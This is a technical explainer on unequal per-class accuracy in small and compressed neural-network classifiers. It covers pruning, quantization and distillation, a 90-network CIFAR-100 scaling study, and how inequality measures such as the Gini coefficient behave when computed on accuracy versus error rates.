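# Unequal accuracy across classes in small and compressed classifiers

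## Why an average can hide classes that a small model fails

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, called classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or a second of sound "stop". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's answers mostly match labels that people supplied. Engineers often need a network with few weights because it has to run on a cheap chip or a small battery, and they usually judge it by the share of answers it gets right. That share can stay fairly high even when the network gets almost every example of some class wrong. Researchers have looked for this failure in image classifiers, intrusion detectors, speech models and medical systems, and they disagree about how much of it is caused by small size itself.

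### From class accuracies to one number

Accuracy is measured on a test set, a group of labelled examples that nobody used to build the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) hold in *Model validation in machine learning* that a test set stops being one as soon as a result from it changes a later decision. If a developer scores fifty models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, on the same 200 examples and keeps the best, that model's expected score is 91.2%.

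Suppose the test set has $N$ examples, $n_c$ of them in class $c$, and the model labels a fraction $a_c$ of that class correctly. This fraction is the class accuracy, also known as recall. The model then gets $n_c a_c$ examples of the class right. Adding up over all $C$ classes and dividing by $N$ gives the aggregate accuracy:

$$A = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{n_c}{N}\, a_c$$

Aggregate accuracy is an average of the class accuracies, weighted by class size. Baygin and colleagues work through a case with classes of 50, 30 and 20 examples. The model gets 45, 25 and 10 of them right, so the class accuracies are 90%, 83.3% and 50%. The aggregate is 80%, even though the model misclassifies half of the smallest class.

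An average can hide a failed class even when all classes are the same size. In a test set with ten classes of 100 images each, a model that gets 90 images right in every class scores 900 out of 1,000. So does a model that gets every image right in nine classes and none in the tenth. Weighting the classes equally doesn't help, since they already have equal weight. Only the individual class accuracies, or a measure of their spread, can distinguish the two models.

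If a class makes up 1% of the test data and a model goes from labelling all of it correctly to labelling none of it correctly, aggregate accuracy falls by one point, provided nothing else changes. In practice, small gains on other classes may offset even that drop. For example, if a model is 95% accurate on every class of a 10,000-example test set and a smaller version gets the whole 1% class wrong, the smaller version loses 95 correct answers. It can match the original's aggregate accuracy by gaining about one point of accuracy on the other 9,900 examples.

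### The datasets

How much a single class weighs depends on the dataset, and five of them come up repeatedly in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of equal size, such as cat, frog and ship. 10,000 of the images are for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and format of images in 100 equal classes, so each class has 100 test images.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for evaluation, or 50 per class.
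- CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with yes/no labels for forty attributes such as blond hair.
- UTKFace has more than 20,000 photographs of faces, labelled by age, gender and ethnicity.

Each class accounts for ten points of aggregate accuracy on CIFAR-10, one point on CIFAR-100 and a tenth of a point on ImageNet, so a complete failure on one class is much easier to miss on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Per-class accuracies are also noisy. With 50 test images and a true accuracy of 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about seven points, so a modest drop in one ImageNet class in one trained network is weak evidence of a real decline.

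### Hard classes, rare classes and subgroups

A rare class has few examples. With few training examples, the network has less to learn from, and with few test examples, the class counts for less in the average. A hard class is one on which models of a given kind have low accuracy, whatever the reason. People often confuse the two because rare classes are often hard.

A network's average accuracy can differ widely from its accuracy on individual classes, even when every class has the same number of training images. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on each of the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the networks averaged 95% but classified only 89% of cats correctly. On CIFAR-100, they classified 95% of motorcycles correctly but only 51% of boys. Duplicating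 images of the hard classes made almost no difference. Adding synthetic images from a diffusion model cut the accuracy gap between the average easy class and the average hard class on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 points to 13.8. Extra images therefore helped when they contained something new, and the number of examples was not the main problem here.

Some classes are likely hard because they resemble another class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that cat and dog are the least accurate CIFAR-10 classes and conjectures that this is because they share so many features. It also reports that different networks have very similar patterns of strong and weak classes, which suggests that the cause lies in the data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) puts more emphasis on the model, arguing that what is difficult for a given network need not match human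 intuition and can't always be identified in advance. It is probably safest to assume that a class's difficulty depends on both the dataset and the kind of model.

Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, found that their smallest networks did well on easy classes and very badly on the hardest, a pattern they call triage. They also warn that a model made small enough to fit on a microcontroller "will sacrifice rare-class performance first". But they used CIFAR-100, where every class is equally common, so their warning about rare classes is an extrapolation from results on hard ones.

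A subgroup is a set of examples that share an attribute, such as age or gender, which need not be what the model predicts. *Change is Hard* (2023) treats imbalance between classes and imbalance between attributes as separate problems. CelebA is the standard example. For the task of telling blond hair from other hair, *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the proportions as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. If a classifier gets every blond man wrong and everyone else right, its overall accuracy is 99%, and its accuracy on the class "blond" is still about 93%, because 14 in 15 blond people in the data are women. Checking accuracy for each class would not reveal that the classifier fails on every blond man.

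In medical imaging, the attribute that separates the cases a model fails on may not have been recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so treated patients dominated the average, even though the untreated patients are the ones whose lives are at risk.

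The second example, on X-rays of bones and joints, shows that a rare subgroup can be easy to classify. The classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, but the AUC there was 0.76, partly because the labels were poor.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, searched automatically for groups of images on which a classifier does poorly. They sorted chest X-rays into fifteen clusters by visual features and the classifier's predictions. Accuracy was around 90% in most clusters and below 60% in some. Splitting the same images by recorded attributes such as sex and age revealed no group with accuracy that low.

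### Why people use small models

Much of the demand for small models comes from microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside wearables, sensors and household appliances. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) estimates that tens of billions ship each year, at a few dollars each. Alnemari and colleagues take 256 KB of working memory and one milliwatt of power as the typical limits. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) measured four boards for a 2022 conference. Each had between 128 and 384 KB of working memory and 1 MB of permanent storage.

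Ordinary networks are far too large for a chip with 320 KB of memory and 1 MB of storage. According to *MCUNet* (2020), the widely used ResNet-50 needs a hundred times the available storage. MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, needs 22 times the available memory. Storage holds the weights, while memory holds the intermediate results of the calculation. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) identifies those intermediate results as the tighter constraint.

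Zhang and colleagues list the usual objections to sending the data to a large model in a data centre instead: privacy, bandwidth, and network delays that rule out a guaranteed real-time response. Energy is another reason to keep networks small. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, cite figures for the chips of the time on which adding two numbers takes 0.9 picojoules, fetching a weight from memory on the chip takes 5, and fetching it from separate memory takes 640. At 640 picojoules per weight, a network with a billion connections, running twenty times a second, would use 12.8 watts on memory access alone. A network small enough to stay on the chip avoids most of this. But the number of weights is only a rough guide to energy use. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026),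 a review of 25 studies, found that the same model's consumption differed more than tenfold between devices.

### Four ways to get one

The most direct way to make a small model is to train a narrow network from scratch, so that its capacity is the same throughout training. Each layer of an image network computes a number of feature maps, or channels, and the designer can specify fewer. Halving the number of channels in every layer leaves roughly a quarter of the weights, because the weights connect the channels of one layer to those of the next.

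Pruning sets a fraction of a larger network's weights to zero. This fraction is called the sparsity, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) describes the recipe that nearly all methods share. The engineer trains the network fully, gives every weight a score (often its absolute size), removes the weights with the lowest scores, and trains the rest a little further to recover the lost accuracy. Many methods repeat the pruning and retraining several times. Removing scattered individual weights saves storage but may not make the network faster on ordinary hardware, so some methods remove whole channels.

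Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8-bit integers leaves 256 possible values and cuts storage to a quarter. Some schemes also round the intermediate results, which saves working memory. Engineers can round the numbers after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the network adapts.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each class as well as from the correct labels. If the teacher gives a picture of a cat a 20% chance of being a dog, the student can learn that the picture somewhat resembles a dog, which the label "cat" alone does not show.

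These methods can be combined, and two models with the same number of weights may have been produced in very different ways. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) write in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that researchers preferred to train a network with excess capacity and then remove it because training a compact network from the start had not given competitive accuracy. Blalock and colleagues found that pruned networks tend to beat unpruned ones of equal size, but that switching to a better architecture usually helps more than pruning.

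### The belief that compression is nearly free

Blalock and colleagues trace pruning back to the late 1980s, but the classic demonstration is by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They had a network of 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits, and they wanted to know which parameters it could do without. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, so a small change to one parameter has almost no first-order effect. What remains is the curvature. They estimated the cost of deleting a parameter $u_k$ as

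$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that parameter. They deleted the parameters with the lowest estimates and retrained. About 1,500 of them, 60% of the total, could go with almost no change in error on either the training or the test digits. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used fuller curvature information to remove more weights at the same error.

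When Le Cun and colleagues cut an entire layer out of an older, larger network, its squared error on new digits rose by half, even though the share of digits it misread fell. Both are overall measures, and the researchers reported no accuracies for individual digits.

Pruning looked even more impressive on deep networks. Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million. Its top-1 error, the share of images for which its single best guess is wrong, fell from 42.78% to 42.77%, a net difference of about five images out of 50,000. They also pruned a larger network, VGG-16, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error fell slightly. Retraining let them remove about nine-tenths of the connections before accuracy began to drop, compared with two-thirds without it. By 2022, Zhang and colleagues could mention in passing that pruning and quantization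 shrink a model with "negligible loss of accuracy".

Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers and found that a large fraction of them replicated the basic result that pruning can shrink a model with little loss of average accuracy. Nearly all the papers measured quality by top-1 accuracy or by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. Hooker and colleagues argued that a small loss is fairly harmless if it is spread evenly across classes, but that top-line accuracy cannot show whether nearly all of it falls on a few.

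The usual tolerances for lost accuracy are loose enough to hide failed classes. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) counts a pruned network as matching the original if its accuracy stays within half a percentage point, and by this standard ResNet-18 can lose about 86% of its weights on ImageNet. Half a point is 250 test images. ResNet-18 starts out about 70% accurate, so it gets about 35 images right in an average class. It could therefore fall to zero on seven such classes and still meet the standard. If it improved a little on the other classes, it could fall to zero on more than seven.

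## Ninety image classifiers of different sizes

To see how small size affects each class, Alnemari and colleagues trained one network design at many sizes in March 2026 and compared the results. They used CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in every class. They trained each network from scratch and removed nothing afterwards, so pruning or rounding cannot have caused the differences between the networks.

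The researchers used two designs. The first, ScaleCNN, is a plain convolutional network, the standard kind for images, which applies small filters across the whole picture. It has four blocks of layers, each with twice as many channels as the one before. They gave the first block eight widths, from 4 to 64 channels, and widened the other blocks in proportion, which produced networks with 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters. The second design was MobileNetV2, the phone network that is too big for a typical microcontroller, in ten widths with 214,000 to 19.8 million parameters. They trained each of the 18 sizes from five random seeds, for a total of 90 networks.

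Within each design, every network had the same training of 200 passes through the images, with random cropping, flipping and blanked-out patches for variety. By the researchers' criterion, most runs had not quite finished improving, so they trained three of the ScaleCNN sizes for 400 passes. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, which suggests that the small networks were not simply short of training time.

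### Easy and hard classes as the network grows

The smallest and largest ScaleCNN networks compare as follows, averaged over five seeds:

| | 22,000 parameters | 4.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate accuracy | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| Mean accuracy of the five best classes | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Mean accuracy of the five worst classes | 10.2% | 52.6% |
| Gini coefficient of class accuracies | 0.257 | 0.087 |

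The networks show the triage pattern, in which the smallest one correctly classifies nearly four in five images from its best classes and one in ten from its worst. With more parameters, accuracy rises by 42 percentage points on the worst classes and 16 on the best. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy, falls to a third of its starting value, and both values are well above what sampling error alone would produce. "Abandoned" is a little strong for the bottom five classes as a group, since random guessing among 100 classes would be right only 1% of the time, but the reported accuracy on the very hardest classes is near zero.

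Most of the improvement comes early. Going from 22,000 parameters to 80,000 adds 15 points of aggregate accuracy, while going from 1.2 million to 4.7 million adds 3.5. Alnemari and colleagues fitted a power law to the error rate $E$ as a function of the number of parameters $N$:

$$E \propto N^{-0.156}$$

Under this law, each doubling of the network removes about a tenth of its errors. The fit is only approximate, because the exponent between neighbouring sizes falls from 0.23 for the smallest networks to 0.10 for the largest. Doubling a small network therefore removes a larger share of its errors than doubling a large one.

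They also tried to derive the exponent from theory. The theory treats a set of images as a list of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each one accounts for, and assumes that a network of a given size captures only the top of the list. The predicted exponent is $\gamma(\beta-1)$, where $\beta$ describes how quickly the patterns become less important and $\gamma$ how efficiently extra parameters capture more of them. For CIFAR-100 they measured $\beta = 1.45$. With the usual estimate of $\gamma = 0.5$, the prediction is 0.225, which is higher than the observed exponent. They then calculated $\gamma = 0.35$ from the observed exponent itself, so the resulting match doesn't test the theory. The theory also doesn't include classes, so it can't be used to predict which ones a small network will fail on.

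MobileNetV2's overall accuracy rose from 51.9% at 214,000 parameters to 67.0% at 2.4 million and 70.0% at 9 million. Its largest version, with 19.8 million parameters, gained only another 0.14 points. In that last step, accuracy on the five worst classes rose by only 0.9 points, and the Gini coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.107 to 0.105. Extra parameters seem to help the hard classes only while they also improve overall accuracy.

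The number of parameters is also a poor guide to capacity when the designs differ. ScaleCNN reached 66.5% accuracy with 307,000 parameters, and MobileNetV2 reached about the same accuracy with nearly eight times as many. The researchers suspect that MobileNetV2, which they describe as designed to run fast and with little computation, has many of its parameters in connecting layers that add little capacity in a narrow network.

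### How a class comes to be abandoned

Alnemari and colleagues call the mechanism straightforward. They say training allocates capacity "roughly in proportion to class learnability", so ambiguous classes receive the least. But they measured neither class learnability nor the capacity devoted to each class. Unless somebody measures learnability separately from small networks' accuracy, the explanation is close to circular.

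There is some theory to support the idea. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a miniature network that must compute a weighted sum of the squares of independent features but has fewer neurons than there are features. Each feature $i$ can occupy an amount of capacity $C_i$ between 0 (ignored) and 1 (a whole dimension to itself), and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions $D$. The best allocation is the one with the lowest loss $L$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. At that optimum, every partly represented feature satisfies

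$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ works like a price. If a little capacity for some feature would reduce the loss by less than this price, that feature gets none at all. In the simplest case, where features can't usefully share a dimension, six features with importances 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and three dimensions to share, the first three get a full dimension each and the last three get nothing. Taking away a dimension raises the price and pushes out one more feature. A shrinking network may therefore lose some abilities completely instead of getting slightly worse at everything.

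The toy problem had features but no classes, though. To apply the idea to CIFAR-100, suppose one feature separates trees from everything else and another separates maples from oaks. The second feature matters for only two of the hundred classes, so a tiny network would plausibly leave it out. The network could then identify a picture as a maple or an oak, but not which of the two.

A network that has lost the distinction between maples and oaks can have perfect accuracy on one class and zero on the other. Suppose it gives every image in a set of 100 maples and 100 oaks a score of 0.51 for maple and 0.49 for oak. A classifier picks the highest-scoring class, so it labels all 200 images "maple", and its accuracy is 100% on maples and 0% on oaks. Swapping the two scores would swap the class accuracies. If the network picked between the two classes at random, its accuracy would be about 50% on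 each. In all three cases it labels about 100 of the 200 images correctly, so its aggregate accuracy is about the same.

Training puts almost no pressure on a network to correct this. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, averaged over images. It is 0.6931 when both scores are 0.50 and 0.6933 when they are 0.51 and 0.49, a difference of 0.0002 that is enough to take one class from half right to entirely wrong.

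Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Classes Are Not Equal*. Once training has converged, the probabilities that a network assigns to a class, summed over all the training images, equal the number of training images in that class. A class can thus receive its full share of probability and still never have the highest score for any image. On ImageNet, they found that the probability networks assign to wrong classes goes mostly to hard classes, and that the confusion is mainly among the hard classes.

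They also tested whether the gaps came from the last layer, which turns a network's internal description of an image into scores for each class. In one test, they replaced the last layer's answer with a vote among the 20 training images whose internal descriptions were most similar. In another, they trained networks with a fixed last layer that treats all classes symmetrically. Large accuracy gaps between classes remained in both tests, which suggests that the internal descriptions don't separate the hard classes. These were large networks, but a tiny one presumably has at least as much trouble.

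Alnemari and colleagues list boy and girl, maple and oak, and leopard and tiger among the hardest classes in their 90-network study, which fits this account fairly well. However, both classes in each pair do badly, whereas the two-class example predicts that one should do well. The networks may be confusing more than two classes. CIFAR-100 has five classes of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) and five of trees, and if a network can't tell five classes apart, one can score 100% while the other four score zero. Alternatively, the favoured class may change from seed to seed, so that neither class in a pair does well on average. Counting which wrong answers the networks gave would settle this, but the study measured only whether each answer was right.

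The answer would affect how to interpret the triage result. If ties like the one between maple and oak are common, a class with zero accuracy may have received at least as much capacity as the class it tied with, and part of the measured inequality is due to chance in which score was slightly higher.

Larger networks separate these classes better, but the improvement is limited. Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and got 98% accuracy on its best class and 51% on its worst, the same figure that Pukowski and Osmani found for boys. On ImageNet, going from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-101 raised accuracy on the hardest third of classes from 59.4% to 61.5% but left the worst class at 16%. Some of these errors come from the labels, because each ImageNet picture has only one label, while a photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a monitor. When Cui and colleagues scored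 the network against a version that accepts several labels, accuracy on the worst class rose to 45%.

### Does a small network make different mistakes?

Alnemari and colleagues also argue that shrinking a network changes which images it gets wrong, and not merely how many. Their evidence is the Jaccard overlap. If $A$ is the set of test images that one network gets wrong and $B$ is the set that another gets wrong, the overlap is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

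$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between the errors of the smallest and largest ScaleCNN networks is 0.35, averaged over all 25 pairings of seeds. The researchers conclude that shrinking the network 200-fold "changes the identity of 65% of errors". But the overlap depends heavily on how many errors each network makes, and the smallest gets 58.3% of images wrong while the largest gets 24.7% wrong. If the small network made every one of the large network's errors plus many of its own, the overlap would still be only 24.7/58.3, or 0.42. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, it would be about 0.21.

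The researchers give both of these reference values and a third, the overlap of 0.70 between two 22,000-parameter networks that differ only in their seed. They subtract 0.35 from 0.70 and attribute the difference to size. This is a mistake, since the smallest and largest networks could have had an overlap of at most 0.42 at those error rates. The researchers' original test had the same problem. They had decided in advance to reject the idea of redistributed errors only if the overlap stayed above 0.90 in every comparison, but even two networks of identical size don't reach that level.

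It is more informative to ask what share of the large network's errors the small one also makes. Rearranging the definition gives the number of shared errors:

$$|A \cap B| = \frac{J}{1+J}\,\bigl(|A| + |B|\bigr)$$

On the 10,000 test images, the small network makes about 5,830 errors and the large one 2,470. With $J = 0.349$, about 2,150 of them are shared:

| | Large network right | Large network wrong |
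|---|---|---|
| Small network right | 3,850 | 320 |
| Small network wrong | 3,680 | 2,150 |

The small network therefore misclassifies about 87% of the images that the large network misclassifies. If their errors were unrelated, it would misclassify 58% of them. On 4,000 images, one network is right and the other is wrong. The small network is wrong on 3,680 of these, so it mostly adds errors to those the large network already makes.

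The remaining 320 images, which the small network gets right and the large one gets wrong, could be a sign of redistribution, but chance also produces such differences. By the same formula, an overlap of 0.70 means two small networks share about 83% of their errors, so each gets roughly 1,000 images wrong that the other gets right. The comparison is imperfect because the large network's errors are probably on harder images, which any small network would tend to miss. A fairer benchmark would be the share of the large network's errors that a second large network also makes. Still, these figures give little reason to think size moves many errors from one image to another.

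Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 and 22 of the older AlexNet and took a majority vote within each group, which removes much of the variation between seeds. Whenever the two groups reached the same accuracy during training, they classified nearly the same images correctly. ResNet-50 then learned more images after AlexNet had stopped improving. Since AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet-50, this is evidence about strong and weak networks more than about large and small ones.

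Some true redistribution does exist. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained 200 copies of each of their networks on CIFAR-10, enough to estimate how often a given design gets a given image right. Wider and deeper networks did better on many images, especially those that smaller networks already got right most of the time, but they did worse on some others. All their networks were at least 92% accurate, so it isn't clear how common such images would be in a comparison with a network that is right only 42% of the time.

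The same caution applies to another claim by Alnemari and colleagues, that two designs of similar size make more similar errors than one design at two different sizes. Networks of similar size tend to have similar accuracy, which allows a high overlap between their errors. For two ScaleCNN networks 33 points apart in accuracy, the overlap can't exceed 0.42, whatever they have learned.

They recommend testing a network at the size at which people will use it, because a large network's errors don't predict a small one's. In fact, the small network is very likely to get an image wrong if the large one does. But the advice still holds, because the small network misses 3,680 of the 7,530 images that the large one gets right, or nearly half, so success at the large size is a poor guide to which images a small network can handle.

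### Why the smallest networks look well calibrated

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. If it is well calibrated, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Alnemari and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into 15 groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

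$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{15} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The smallest ScaleCNN had the lowest error of all 18 sizes, 0.013. The error in ScaleCNN rose to 0.110 at 1.2 million parameters, then fell to 0.082 at 4.7 million. In MobileNetV2, the error rose with size, from 0.016 to 0.072.

The smallest network is unreliable despite its low calibration error of 0.013. Its accuracy was only 41.7%, and its average confidence was suitably low at 42.5%. The researchers attribute the low error to this match between the overall averages, and doubt whether the match holds at each level of confidence. They are too cautious, because the calibration formula already compares average confidence with accuracy within each of 15 confidence groups, and the typical gap is only 1.3 points. The more serious problem is that every group mixes all 100 classes.

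A low calibration error can hide very unequal accuracy across classes, as the maple and oak example shows. The network there predicts "maple" with 51% confidence and is right 50% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.01, slightly better than that of the smallest ScaleCNN, yet it gets every oak wrong. A network that predicted "maple" with 1% confidence for every image in CIFAR-100 would have a calibration error of zero.

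The small network's confidence averaged 57% on right answers and 32% on wrong ones, so a device could decline to answer when confidence is low, or pass the image to a larger model. The 1.2-million-parameter network is less suited to this if the device treats its confidence as the probability that it is right, because it was 83% confident on average but 72% accurate. This gap is about equal to its calibration error, so the network must have been overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

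Overfitting probably explains some of this. The largest ScaleCNN fitted its training images almost perfectly but still misclassified a quarter of the test images, and training does little to lower a network's confidence when its predictions on the training images are nearly always right. But overfitting wouldn't explain why the network with 4.7 million parameters was better calibrated than the one with 1.2 million.

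### One dataset and one way of shrinking

All 90 networks were trained on the same collection of 32×32 images. The main figures vary little between seeds (the smallest network's Gini coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.011), but we can't infer from this whether the pattern would hold for larger photographs or for sound. The researchers varied only the networks' width, not their depth. The number of parameters, the amount of computation and the memory for intermediate results all grew together, so the study can't separate their effects.

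Alnemari and colleagues trained each network at its final size and compressed none of them, although they often write of "compression". This makes the study a fairly clean test of the effect of small size, but a network pruned to 22,000 weights might fail on different classes from one that had 22,000 from the start. They propose pruning and quantizing their trained networks as a next step.

All classes in the study were equally common, so its results also can't support the researchers' remarks about rare classes, such as uncommon medical conditions and unusual road scenes. Testing those remarks would require varying the number of training images per class as well as the size of the network.

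The researchers suggest repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10, on a reduced version of ImageNet and on a set of spoken commands. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

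## How inequality between classes is measured

Alnemari and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to show that small networks treat classes less equally than large ones. Economists first applied it to incomes, which have no upper limit, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. This makes the coefficient misleading for classifiers, because the conclusion can depend on whether it is calculated from right answers or wrong ones. The other common measures also have weaknesses, which are easiest to see in a small example.

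### Five classes and eight measures

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals into five classes, and the test set has 100 photographs of each:

| Class | Photographs it gets right | Photographs it gives this label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Horse | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 70 | 140 | 0.58 |
| Cat | 50 | 140 | 0.42 |
| Fox | 10 | 20 | 0.17 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. Recall is the class accuracy, which is 10% for foxes. Precision is the share of photographs the classifier labels "fox" that show one, here 10 out of 20, or 50%.

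The Gini coefficient starts from the mean absolute difference, $\Delta$. This is the average gap between two classes picked at random, where the same class may come up twice. For $C$ classes with accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_C$ and mean $\bar a$,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}|a_i-a_j|, \qquad G = \frac{\Delta}{2\bar a}$$

The five classes give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
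|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 300 right out of 500 | 60% |
| Worst-class accuracy | Fox | 10% |
| Bottom-2 accuracy | Mean of cat and fox | 30% |
| Gap | Cow minus fox | 80 points |
| Standard deviation | Root of the mean squared distance from 60% | 28.3 points |
| Mean absolute difference | 760 points over 25 pairs | 30.4 points |
| Gini coefficient | 30.4 / (2 × 60) | 0.253 |
| Macro-F1 | Mean of the five F1 values | 0.573 |

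Bottom-2 accuracy is a case of bottom-*k* accuracy, the mean over the *k* worst classes. With 100 classes, researchers often take the bottom five.

### What each measure misses

Worst-class accuracy depends on only one of the five classes, and the difference between the best and worst accuracies depends on two. Some people divide the best accuracy by the worst instead, but that ratio is undefined when the worst class has zero accuracy, even though a measure of inequality is especially useful in that case. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) found the same flaw in a ratio measure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is undefined if any group has no errors.

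The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient use every class, but they don't distinguish a class far below the rest from one far above. For example, one network might score 50% on four classes and 100% on the fifth, while another scores 70% on four and 20% on the fifth. Both have a mean of 60%, a gap of 50 points, a standard deviation of 20 points and a Gini coefficient of 0.133, although the second is much worse for anyone who needs the fifth class.

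Macro-F1 is an average, so with 100 classes, an F1 of zero on one class lowers it by at most 0.01. It also depends on which classes are wrongly predicted. If the network above had predicted each label exactly 100 times, with the same class accuracies, its macro-F1 would have been 0.60 instead of 0.573. Macro-F1 is useful for revealing failures on rare classes. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that a program that never predicts cancer is over 99% accurate if fewer than 1% of people have it. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.50, because its F1 for cancer is zero.

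Measured inequality also depends on how the classes are defined. Howard and colleagues give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each, so the coefficient drops to zero. (Their version multiplies the formula above by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of groups, because the plain formula gives values that are too low when there are few groups. This raises the result by a quarter for five classes and by 1% for 100.) Similarly, if a developer merged "boy" and "girl" into "child", confusions between the two would no longer count as errors.

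### Right answers or wrong answers

A class with 90% accuracy has a 10% error rate, so it seems that inequality in accuracy and inequality in errors ought to be the same thing. In percentage points they are. If two classes are 80 points apart in accuracy, they are 80 points apart in errors, and $\Delta$ doesn't change. But the Gini coefficient divides $\Delta$ by twice the mean, and the mean does change:

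$$G_{\text{error}} = \frac{\Delta}{2(1-\bar a)} = G_{\text{accuracy}} \times \frac{\bar a}{1-\bar a}$$

For the five animals, the Gini coefficient is 0.253 for accuracy and 0.38 for errors. The gap can be much larger. A network that gets 99 classes entirely right and one entirely wrong has a Gini coefficient of 0.99 for errors but only 0.01 for accuracy, which looks like near-perfect equality.

This affects the study of 90 networks. Alnemari and colleagues published the first two rows below, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic:

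| | 22,000 parameters | 4.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| Gini coefficient of accuracy | 0.257 | 0.087 |
| Gini coefficient of errors | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Mean absolute difference | 21 points | 13 points |

Inequality between classes falls by two-thirds as the network grows if it is measured using accuracy, but rises by over 40% if it is measured using error rates. The same reversal appears when the five worst classes are compared with the five best. The worst five have about four times the error rate of the best five in the small network (90% against 22%), and about eight times in the large one (47% against 6%).

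I don't think this overturns the triage finding, because the difference between classes also shrinks in percentage points. But the threefold fall in the Gini coefficient seems to overstate the drop in inequality. The typical difference between classes falls by about 40%, and the rest of the fall comes from dividing by a mean that has nearly doubled.

Health economists have faced this problem too, because many measures of health also have a maximum. *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality* (Clarke, Gerdtham et al., 2002) compared Sweden and Australia using a questionnaire that rates health on eight scales. It used the concentration index, a measure related to the Gini coefficient that tracks how health varies with income. On two of the eight scales, measuring ill health instead of health reversed which country was more unequal. An index based on absolute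 differences gave the same ranking either way.

Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, called the classical measures one-sided and derived replacements that work for both attainment and shortfall. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, studied which measures rank two populations the same way whether applied to attainment or shortfall. They found that no relative measure, which depends on proportions, does this, but that some absolute measures, which don't change when everyone gains the same amount, do, including the variance and the mean absolute difference.

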